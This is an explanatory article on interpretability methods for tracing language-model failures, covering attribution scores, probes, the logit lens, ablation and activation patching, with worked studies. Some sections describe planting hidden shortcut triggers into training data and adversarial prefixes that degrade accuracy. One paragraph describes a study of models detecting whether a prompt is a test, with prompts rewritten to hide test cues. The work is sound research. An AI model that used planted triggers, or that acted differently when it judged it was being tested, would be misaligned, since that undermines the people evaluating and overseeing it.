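The researchers' strongest test was to add meaningless phrases made from high-scoring words. The system's normal accuracy was 61.1%. Putting "in not a lot of words", "in not many words" or "what is the answer to" in front of each question lowered it to between 31.7% and 35.5%. The system answered only 19% of the questions correctly in all three versions. Any odd opening might confuse a system, so the researchers also tried "tell me", "answer this" and "answer this for me" as controls, because their words had low scores. With these, it answered 46.9% of the questions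 correctly in all three versions. The control prefixes are shorter on average, but length can't be the whole explanation, because "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and accuracy was 32.5% with the first and 49.8% with the second.

A second system answered questions about tables by choosing a series of operations, such as "take the first row". The scores indicated which words triggered which operations. The word "not" could trigger "next" or "last", for example. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote four empty phrases containing such triggers and put them before or after the questions. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3% when a question counted only if the system answered it correctly with every phrase. Under the same rule, two control phrases lowered accuracy to 27.1%. Four phrases give a system more chances to fail than two, so it is fairer to compare single phrases.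 The least harmful trigger phrase lowered accuracy to 23.5%, while the most harmful control phrase lowered it only to 29.5%.

The scores also helped expose correct answers that the table system reached for bad reasons. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it gave the right answer, but the word "gold" had triggered "first", which picks the top row. This works only if the table is sorted by medals. Rearranging the rows of the tables lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 23%.

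In all these tests, the researchers designed the edits to exploit what the scores had shown. It is harder to use the scores to predict the effect of edits that someone else designed without them. Mudrakarta and colleagues tried this with 1,000 of the distracting sentences that Jia and Liang's method adds to paragraphs. Sentences that lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question failed to fool the system 63% of the time, while the others failed 40% of the time. The scores therefore helped predict which sentences would fail, but predictions about individual sentences would often have been wrong.

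### Planting a cause to test the scores

To measure how good the scores are, researchers need to know which words a model used. They can train a rule into the model and check whether the scores reveal it. This is better than asking people to mark the important words, because a model may reach the right answer from different words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of scoring methods, recommends planting shortcuts in models for this reason.

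Bastings and colleagues invented special tokens that occurred nowhere in their data, here written #0 and #1, and used them to plant three types of shortcut:

- **Single token.** A text containing #0 has label 0, and a text containing #1 has label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same rule applies, but only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** The text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label.

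They inserted these tokens into copies of real texts, labelled the copies according to the rule, and added them to the original training data, making it 20% larger. For the two rules that involve a combination of tokens, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a model couldn't succeed by noticing one token alone.

The researchers then made two checks. A model trained on the mixed data should get almost everything right on a test set where the rule determines every label, and the lowest accuracy on any such test was 99.7%. An identical model trained only on the original data should do no better than chance on the same test, and it scored 50%. These results show that the model has learned the planted rule and that nothing else in the texts would have been enough to predict the labels. Ordinary words in a review might still contribute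 when they agree with the planted label, so the researchers repeated the experiment with test texts whose planted label contradicted the original one. The results were very similar.

For each text, they ranked the tokens by score and calculated two measures. Precision at k is the share of the top k places that go to planted tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the rule:

precision at k = (planted tokens among the k highest scores) / k

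Mean rank is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a rule has two tokens and they come 1st and 30th, the precision is 0.5 and the rank is 30.

The table gives the range of precision over three data sets: short film reviews, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Besides BERT, the team tested an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time. All the integrated-gradient results here explain the logit.

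| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient (mean) | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT, gradient-times-input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 |
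| BERT, LIME, 3,000 versions | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient (length) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient-times-input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME, 3,000 versions | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient beat every more sophisticated method, although other researchers had dismissed it because it can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. Using the mean of the same gradients instead cut precision by more than half, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. Bastings and colleagues point out that another team had used the mean and found a planted token in only 12–13% of cases, which could easily have led readers to conclude that gradients don't work.

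Other small choices also affected precision. With integrated gradients on BERT, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the precision for a single token in the Wikipedia comments from 0.70 to 0.28. Increasing the number of points on the path from 100 to 1,000 made hardly any difference. With LIME, however, increasing the number of versions of the text from 100 to 1,000 raised the precision for a single token in the same comments from 0.67 to 0.98.

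No ranking method worked reliably across settings. Ranking tokens by the length of the gradient worked well for BERT, but in an LSTM it usually found only one of the two tokens. Gradient-times-input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but for the token-in-context shortcut in long reviews, its precision was 0.35 and its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 expected from a random order. The token it missed had probably received a negative score, which put it near the bottom of the list, so a researcher editing words in that order would have tried nearly every other word first.

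These results come from one trained copy of each model, on English texts with two possible labels. The special tokens are also an unusually clean shortcut, since they always indicate the correct label when they appear in training. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested a more realistic shortcut, actors' names. They trained GPT-2 on 24,862 film reviews and arranged for one actor to appear only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Although the names occurred in only 0.3% of the training data, putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy on those reviews from 84% to 54%.

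The team then took 1,000 positive reviews and compared the scores for the "negative" actor with the scores for a random name in the same place. LIME and a new score that Eshuijs and colleagues based on the model's attention heads both separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. The new score takes one run of the model, while LIME takes 3,000. But they had designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these shortcuts, which gave it an advantage. They also warn that it could give a high score to a full stop just because the model has gathered information from the rest of the sentence there.

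### Models that stay confident on nonsense

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure called input reduction, which deletes the lowest-scoring word from a question, recalculates the scores, and repeats this for as long as the model gives the same answer. The procedure usually leaves nonsense, even though the remaining words should be the ones that matter. For example, a system that answered questions about paragraphs correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments". It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

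This was typical. Questions about paragraphs and photographs both shrank to an average of 2.3 words. People's F1 score on the questions about paragraphs fell from 81% with the full questions to 32% with the shortened ones. They preferred a shortened question to one with the same number of words kept at random only 54% of the time.

One response is that the scores are fine and the model is at fault. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the word "Broncos" had the lowest score. Without it, nobody could tell which of the two teams in the paragraph the question was about, but the system gave the same answer with about the same confidence. The low score was therefore correct because the system wasn't using the word, which is valuable to know when looking for the cause of failures.

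Feng and colleagues tested this diagnosis by training the models to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. The question about Tesla then shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. On average, questions about paragraphs kept 5.0 words instead of 2.3, and accuracy on normal questions didn't suffer. Training on randomly shortened questions didn't help in this way. These results are good evidence that the models' overconfidence caused much of the nonsense, though people still scored only 52% on the new shortened questions.

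Part of the problem lies with the scores themselves. As words are deleted, the scores of the remaining words can change abruptly. In one question about a contest, "advertisement" had the highest score after one deletion and the lowest after the next, even though each deleted word had been the least important at the time. A list of scores describes only one exact sentence and doesn't show which group of words would be enough to produce the answer.

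Another, simpler reason not to take a word like "did" for the cause of an answer is that the experimenters shortened only the question and left the paragraph or photograph in place. Some answers may have come mainly from the paragraph or photograph. The photograph system, for instance, could often answer even when the question was empty.

### Same prediction, different explanation

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that tries to change the importance scores of a sentence's words without changing the sentence's meaning or the label a model gives it. The program swaps words for near-synonyms, keeps only the versions with the original label, and selects the one whose scores have changed the most. We might expect similar scores when two sentences mean the same and get the same label.

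The researchers ranked the words by score before and after the swaps and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical. For short film reviews classified by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the correlation for integrated gradients fell to 0.65 when the program changed up to 10% of the words, and to 0.31 when it changed 40–50%. LIME's rankings were about as easy to disturb.

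The selected swaps lowered the correlation to 0.65, but random swaps from the same candidates had already lowered it to 0.80, so most of the drop from 1 occurs without any attempt to mislead. The correlation also covers every word, including those with scores near zero, whose order means little. For the same reviews, 77% of the words in the top half stayed there after the selected swaps and 81% after random ones, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

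A model's output can change even when its label doesn't. In one example, word swaps turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". DistilBERT labeled both negative, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. The swaps nearly changed the label, so there is no reason why the word-importance scores for the two sentences should match. Lower confidence can't explain all the changes in scores, though, because RoBERTa's scores changed about as much as DistilBERT's, and RoBERTa's average confidence was 0.98 both before and after the swaps.

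Sinha and colleagues leave open whether the models or the scoring methods cause the instability. Scores for a version of BERT trained to resist misleading edits were even less stable than DistilBERT's, but a comparison with the same BERT before that training would have been more informative. Because the scores are unstable, it makes sense to calculate them for many similar inputs and look for words that recur, as Mudrakarta and colleagues did, before choosing an edit.

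### Scores for models that write

A classifier has one output to explain, but each token in a chatbot's answer is both an output and an input for the tokens after it. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and we want to explain "noir". The French words before it make an adjective likely, but the English word "black" determines which adjective. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that a score for generated text has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies what is being explained, which words can receive credit, and what stays fixed.

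Nguyen applied integrated gradients to answers that OLMoE, an open language model, gave to 120 short factual questions. On average, 29% of the total score went to words the model had just written, 25% to the question, 36% to formatting tokens (especially the marker that opens the text), and the rest to general instructions. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed and scored only the prompt, the ranking of the prompt words by score changed considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings.

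Word-importance scores can lead a researcher to the wrong cause. Gemma usually traced the steps of randomNum correctly before giving the wrong range, so scores for the "9" in its answer might well concentrate on Gemma's own preceding words. A researcher relying on those scores could overlook the prompt, even though renaming two parameters in it removed nearly all the errors.

One remedy is to trace influence back through the generated text to the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces CAGE, which does this. CAGE did better than scoring the prompt directly in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, across two sets of questions with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B.

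Importance scores also depend on which output is measured. When Nguyen scored the same token by its logit, its probability and the logarithm of its probability, the rank correlations between the resulting lists were only 0.47 to 0.62. A word can raise a token's probability by making all the rival answers less likely, without raising the token's own logit, so it can be important on one measure and not on another. To explain an error, it makes sense to score the difference between the wrong token's logit and the right token's, because the question is why the model chose one over the other.

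In some large models, integrated gradients scores also fail to add up to the total change in output that they are meant to explain. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many MLPs and sends each token to a few of them. Along the path from the baseline to the real input, the choice of MLPs can switch suddenly, causing a jump in the output that the gradients don't capture. With 200 points on the path, the scores typically missed the true total by 47%. Keeping the choice of MLPs fixed reduced this to 17%. The scores still ranked the words usefully. For 91% of the tokens Nguyen examined, deleting words in order of score had more effect than deleting them in random order, although beating random order is a weak test.

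Deletion tests like this are now the usual way to compare scores on large models, where planting a cause takes extra training. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses deletion as one of four tests on six models. These tests are weakened by the fact that removing words creates text unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful score. The score must predict the effects of a stated set of edits, and those edits must produce inputs the model is prepared for. The paper argues that gradient scores fail the first condition, because a tiny change isn't the same as a real edit, and that scores based on hiding words fail the second.

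The way a test uses word-importance scores can also favour the wrong method. In a popular version, each word's chance of staying in the text equals its score, and a method does well if the model's output hardly changes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method can improve its result by giving everything a higher score. If its scores average 0.8, about 80% of the words remain, compared with about 30% for a method whose scores average 0.3. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen for that method so that the expected share of words kept is the same for all methods. When they compared methods on Llama and Mistral models this way, no single method was best at finding words sufficient to preserve the output.

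Some evidence suggests that gradients remain useful on newer models. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, found that gradients helped to predict decisions based on planted rules when several other internal readings did not. Researchers also still use scores to choose edits, much as Mudrakarta and colleagues did. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied small models that had to judge whether a prompt came from a test or from a real user. They used integrated gradients to collect phrases that pushed the models towards "test", and had another language model rewrite prompts to avoid those phrases. The rewriting changed just under half of the judgments. They compared it with steering and with both together, but not with rewriting based on low-scoring phrases, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from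 choosing the right words and how much from rewriting the prompt at all.

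## How is a failure traced to particular layers and components?

Deleting, replacing or scoring words can show which part of a prompt an error depends on, but not where in the model the error arises. A model might never compute the range of randomNum, or it might compute it and then lose it in a later layer. Researchers distinguish these cases by examining the activations between the prompt and the answer, mostly using four methods.

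| Method | Question it answers | Observes or intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Can a simple classifier read this property from the activations here? | Observes |
| Logit lens | What would the model predict if it stopped at this layer? | Observes |
| Ablation | Does the output depend on this component at all? | Intervenes |
| Activation patching | Does this activation carry the difference between two prompts? | Intervenes |

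### Probes

To build a probe for negation, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, some with a negation and some without, and stores the activation at one layer and position for each. The researcher then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart from those activations alone. The simplest kind computes z = Wh, where h is the activation, W is a table of learned numbers, and z holds one score for each possible label. Training changes only W, not the language model. Repeating this at every layer shows where negation becomes readable from the activations.

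A probe can score well by memorising. If "apple" appears in both the training and the test data, a probe for the number of p's can learn the right answer for "apple" without reading any count from the activation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of letter counting, prevented this by using different words for training and testing.

Even a reliable probe shows only that information is present in an activation, not that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and had them write the second. They trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. That word came about eight tokens later on average. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did far better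 in couplets than in ordinary text, where they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the rhyme was also much easier to decode at the line break than at the positions just after it. These results alone do not show that the three models choose their rhyme at the line break.

Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it hardly ever switched at any layer, although replacing the activation at the rhyme word itself worked well. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between models is large. All three models' activations at the line break contained the rhyme, but only Gemma used it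 from that position when generating the second line.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. A model normally converts its residual stream into next-token scores after the last layer. With the logit lens, a researcher applies the same conversion to the residual stream hₖ after an earlier layer k:

Pₖ = softmax(W · norm(hₖ))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. At the last layer, the result must equal the model's actual output, so comparing the two is a useful way to check the code.

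A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In a passage about a model with 175 billion parameters, GPT-2's top guess for the word after "175" was "million" at an earlier layer and a comma by the end. It never settled on "billion". In general, the guesses started as nonsense, became words of roughly the right type, and then came close to the final answer, often well before the last layer. When tracing a failure, the most useful sign is a correct answer that ranks first in the middle layers but not at the end.

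An answer's absence from the logit lens output is weaker evidence than its presence. In another of the post's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, but the logit lens ranked the word first only in the last layers. The model must have kept enough information to copy the word, either at another position or in a form that the conversion table doesn't translate into it. The method also works poorly on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that for GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens gives nothing intelligible before layer 21, while a readout trained separately for each layer gives intelligible results there.

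A related method, direct logit attribution, uses the fact that the final residual stream is a sum that includes the output of every head and MLP. A researcher can put each output through the conversion table separately, holding the final rescaling fixed, to get the number of logits it added to or subtracted from a token's score. This shows what each component wrote to the stream, but not what would have happened without it, because later components might have responded differently.

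### Ablation

In zero ablation, a researcher sets a component's output to zero while the model runs and measures how the answer changes. In mean ablation, the researcher instead replaces the output with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a model. Suppose one number in a head's output always lies between 9 and 11, and later layers have adapted to a value of about 10. Setting it to zero gives those layers an input that never occurred in training, while setting it to 10 removes only the variation between texts, which is the part that can carry information about a particular prompt.

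Either way, removing a component can show that it matters without showing what it does. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a model uses the facts that the text is English, that a place should come next and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing a component that supplies any of these may make the answer wrong. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

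### Activation patching step by step

Patching helps narrow down where a failure arises by replacing an activation with the corresponding one from a similar prompt. The invented review classifier described earlier labels "The food wasn't bad" positive and "The food was not bad" negative. A researcher would take the following steps to find where the two runs diverge.

1. **Choose a minimal pair.** The prompt that works is called clean and the prompt that fails is called corrupted. They should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. GPT-2 splits "wasn't" into "wasn" and "'t", so these two sentences match.
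2. **Run the clean prompt** and store its activations.
3. **Run the corrupted prompt** and record the logit difference, here the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative".
4. **Run the corrupted prompt again**, but at one layer and position overwrite the activation with the stored clean one. The rest of the computation continues as normal.
5. **Compute how much of the gap the patch closed:**

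restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch. Then

restored = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

The patch has closed three quarters of the gap, and since 2 is above zero, the classifier now answers "positive". A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, 1 means it fully restored the clean result, and a negative value means it made the error worse. If the clean and corrupted results are nearly equal, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small changes produce very large values. Datta and colleagues therefore used only pairs in which the clean logit difference was positive and exceeded the corrupted one by more than 0.5.

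The researcher then repeats the last two steps for other layers and positions. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives a real example from GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". The prompt has 14 tokens and the model has 12 layers, so patching the residual stream at every layer and position takes 168 runs.

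The results at the two ends of the model are guaranteed by the setup. Before the first layer, the prompts differ only in the swapped name, so restoring it fully restores the answer. After the last layer, the model reads its answer from the final position, so restoring that position has the same effect. The discovery is that the relevant information stayed at the swapped name until about layers 7 and 8, then moved to the final position without stopping at any token in between. As Nanda points out, this shows where the information goes but not what the model does with it.

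Researchers usually patch the whole residual stream first, then smaller parts such as single attention heads or neurons. Patching one part at a time can miss parts that work together. When Ma and Rui patched single heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, none had a measurable effect, but patching five at once produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for simplified models that patching a single place can't detect certain interactions between components. Researchers can also use path patching, a stricter variant that limits a patch's effect to one route through the model instead of letting it influence every later component.

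### Reversing the direction

The steps above copy clean activations into a failing run, which tests whether an activation is *sufficient* to restore the right answer. Copying corrupted activations into a working run tests whether the clean activation was *necessary* to keep the answer right. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these tests are not symmetric. They imagine a component C that produces the answer from two earlier components, A and B.

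| How C works | Clean activation into the failing run | Corrupted activation into the working run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Only patching C restores the answer | Patching A, B or C breaks the answer |
| C needs either A or B | Patching A, B or C restores the answer | Only patching C breaks the answer |

If C needs both A and B, restoring only A has no effect because B is still wrong. If either one is enough, corrupting only A has no effect because B still supplies the answer, as when a review contains both "9/10" and "masterpiece".

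In the review example, suppose that patching the failing run's activation into the working run lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2.5. The patch removes (3 − 2.5)/4, or one eighth, of the gap. Patching in both directions therefore shows that the activation is nearly enough to fix the failing run but that the working run barely depends on it, so some other part of the model probably carries the same information.

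Patching a single component can fix a failure even when the correct answer also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean activation restores the answer, because that activation already reflects the information the head copied.

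### Why logit difference is usually the better measure

Probability is easier to understand than logit difference, but it distorts the size of an effect. Suppose only two answers are possible and a component adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference was −1, the probability of the right answer rises from 27% to 73%. If it was already 4, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Measured by logit difference, the component's effect is about the same in both cases, because components add to the residual stream and the logits are roughly a linear function of that stream.

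The logit difference also cancels out effects unrelated to the error. A head that raises the logits of all names equally changes the probability of "Mary" but not the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John".

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that measuring patching effects by probability can miss an important component. GPT-2 small has an attention head in its last layer that works against the right name, and a researcher tracing a failure is often looking for this kind of component. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its patching effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant lowering the probability of the right name by more than 2.7 percentage points. But the right name had a probability of only about 3% in the corrupted run, so it had almost no room to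 fall. Patching the head lowered it by 2.2 points, and the head was not detected. It stood out when they measured the effect by logit difference.

Logit difference also has a weakness, because it rises when a patch only suppresses the wrong answer. In the review example, a patch that removed all preference between the labels would give a logit difference of 0, which the formula would count as (0 + 1)/4 = 0.25 restored. With a clean value of 3 and a corrupted value of −3, the same damage would count as half restored. It is therefore worth checking whether the right answer's own logit rose.

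### From mediation analysis to causal tracing

Vig and colleagues started this line of research with their work on gender bias in GPT-2. They took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may act on an illness directly, and also give patients headaches for which they take aspirin, which affects the illness too. In a language model, the edit to the prompt corresponds to the drug and an internal component corresponds to the aspirin.

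A component's *indirect effect* is the change in the model's output when the text still has "nurse" but the component is given the value it would have if the text had "man". This intervention is called activation patching. The *direct effect* is the change in output when the text has "man" but the component keeps its "nurse" value. In another experiment, the team changed "she" to "he" in sentences about two people with different jobs and intervened on GPT-2 small's attention heads. Intervening on ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

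Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the approach to facts and called it causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL should answer "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", rather than writing a second prompt, and then restored clean activations one place at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, after layer 15, was enough to recover 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position seemed to come from MLPs, since restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

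The noise itself affected the result. The peak in the middle MLP layers became much less distinct when Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with another of the same length in tokens, which kept the corrupted prompt an ordinary sentence. With noise, the peak was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise disrupts more than the fact in question. In the sentences about John and Mary, for instance, certain heads normally direct 58% of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they directed 26% to one name and 21% to the other, unlike their behaviour on any normal sentence. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the results from noise, but they recommend swapping words wherever a suitable swap exists.

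### The edit defines the question

Patching can explain only the difference between the two prompts. Whatever the prompts share is the same in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much this matters with different partners for "The Colosseum is in":

- "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with which landmark it is.
- An Italian version of the sentence locates those that deal with the language.
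- Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates those that select which fact about the landmark to recall.

None of these pairs would reveal how the model knows that a place should come next, because that is true of every version.

Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small show the same thing with real components. Three heads copy the right name to the output. Patching detected only one of them when the researchers corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John", but nearly every version of the method detected all three when they changed the first two names instead. A researcher who had tried only the first edit might have reported that the other two heads don't contribute.

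It is therefore even more important here that an input edit change only one thing. If it changes two, patching will find the components that respond to either of them. For randomNum, patching between the version with "max" and "min" and the version with "a" and "b" would show where the misleading names take effect. Patching between the original and a version with "offset" would also pick up components that respond to the helpful new name. *how to think about activation patching*, an excerpt from Nanda's post, adds that a finding is established only for the kind of prompt that produced it, and that the same component may do something quite different in other text.

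### Attribution patching

Every patch requires another run of the model. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Patching each neuron in a larger model takes far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

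Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects at once from gradients. For an activation a,

estimated change in logit difference = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂(logit difference)/∂a

The gradient comes from the corrupted run, and the bracketed term is the change the patch would make to the activation. The method closely resembles gradient-times-input, but it uses activations in place of word embeddings and the other prompt in place of a baseline of zero. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together require about as much compute as four ordinary runs. For the heads of GPT-2 XL, real patching requires about 30,000 times as much compute.

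The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the original activation to the patched one. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, this worked well for the outputs of single heads and badly for the whole residual stream, where a patch makes a much larger change. Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the method misses important components. In the first, an attention weight is already close to its maximum. Small changes hardly affect it, so the gradient is nearly zero, although the full patch might move the attention elsewhere. In the second, a component's effects nearly cancel. If it adds 1.0 to the logit difference directly and removes 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1, but a small error that turns 0.9 into 1.0 makes the estimate zero.

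Their improved version recalculates the attention weights exactly and repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked at a time, which breaks up the cancellations. They still treat the result only as a ranking, and actually patch the top components to confirm them. This removes false positives but can't recover a component that the estimate ranked near the bottom, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to check for large effects it missed. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, report that attribution patching beat all the automated methods that existed at the time at finding which connections matter for a task.

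### A worked failure: "do not use the word"

A chatbot that is asked for the capital of France and told not to use the word "Paris" may still answer "Paris". In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) investigated why by applying the logit lens, direct logit attribution and activation patching to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

Rana collected 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, including facts, idioms with the last word missing and surreal sentences. A separate language model answered each question without seeing the intended word, and Rana kept the question only if the model's answer matched that word. Each question then appeared in two prompts that required exactly one English word, one of which also banned the expected word. The model being tested answered each prompt 16 times, which gave 40,000 answers to prompts with the ban.

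The best predictor of failure was how likely the word had been without the ban. The model broke the ban in 5% of answers when the word's original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more. Individual questions varied widely around this trend, so Rana compared questions of similar original probability to investigate why some bans worked and others didn't. Rana counted a question as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the banned word, which was true of 624 questions.

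The model paid more attention to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so this pattern can't explain why it failed. Someone who examined only the failures could have mistaken it for the cause.

The logit lens was more informative. Up to layer 21, the banned word had a probability near zero in every group. After that, the failures and successes diverged with the ban in place. Among questions where the word had originally been very likely, its probability without the ban reached 94% in the failures and 93% in the successes. With the ban, it still reached 86% in the failures, but in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 22%.

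Direct logit attribution suggested which components were involved. For the same group of questions, the MLP in layer 27 added 12.4 logits to the banned word in the failures and 9.7 in the successes. Attention in that layer removed 0.8 logits in the failures and 1.2 in the successes. Both differences favour the banned word in the failures, but the MLP's is about seven times as large as attention's.

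Rana then patched 250 questions, 125 failures and 125 successes, with 50 from each of five ranges of original probability. At each layer, Rana copied the residual stream from the run without the ban into the run with the ban. One prompt has an extra sentence, so most positions in the two prompts don't correspond. Rana therefore patched only the position where the answer begins, which both prompts have. The table gives the change in the banned word's probability, in percentage points.

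| Layers patched | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 1 either way | less than 1 either way |
| 18–19 | +1 to +3 | −1 to 0 |
| 20–23 | +1 to +6 | −5 to −14 |
| 24–25 | +2 to +7 | −14 to −15 |
| 26–27 | +24 to +38 | −11 to −14 |

Patching after layer 27 must reproduce the answer to the prompt without the ban, because no layers remain to change it. Only the earlier rows are therefore informative. In the successful cases, removing the ban's effect after layer 25 made little difference, presumably because layers 26 and 27 could still read the ban from earlier positions and apply it. Removing it after layer 26 raised the banned word's probability by 24 points. Much of the successful suppression therefore seems to happen in the last two layers, which fits the late fall that the logit lens showed. Patching only the attention output of a single layer never changed the probability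 by more than 10 points.

In the patched failures, removing the ban's effect made the banned word *less* likely, so the ban had been raising its probability. Most failures don't follow this pattern. Rana sampled evenly across the five ranges, so only about a fifth of the patched failures can have come from the questions where the word was originally most likely, while 70% of all failures did. In that group, the ban usually lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. Across all 624 failures, naming the word raised its probability in 27%, and the ban lowered it by more than 10 points in 40%. In the remaining third, the ban changed it little. Telling a model not to say a word can therefore make the model say it, but more often the ban is too weak.

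Rana lists several reasons for caution. The study covers one model and one-word answers, and tracks only the first token of multi-token words. It patches one position and doesn't test individual heads or MLPs, so the large MLP contribution in layer 27 has been observed but not tested causally. Part of the gap between failures and successes follows from how failure is defined, since the banned word can only be the top answer if its probability is high. The figures here come from a revised version of the paper. Rana reran every experiment for it after finding errors in the first version, including patching code that reused stored activations that earlier patches had altered.

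The choice of prompts also limits what patching can show. Rana's pairs differ in whether the ban is present, so patching between them shows where the ban takes effect but not why the same ban works for one question and fails for another. To explain that, a researcher would need pairs with the same question and two wordings of the ban, only one of which the model obeys.

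## Can a failure be explained by the concepts a model represents?

Activation patching might trace a review classifier's error to the MLP in layer 8 at the word "bad", but this locates the error without explaining it. A more useful explanation would be that the activation there represents a negative opinion and contains nothing about negation. To explain failures in terms of such concepts, researchers have to break activations into parts that people can recognise.

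### Why single neurons are hard to read

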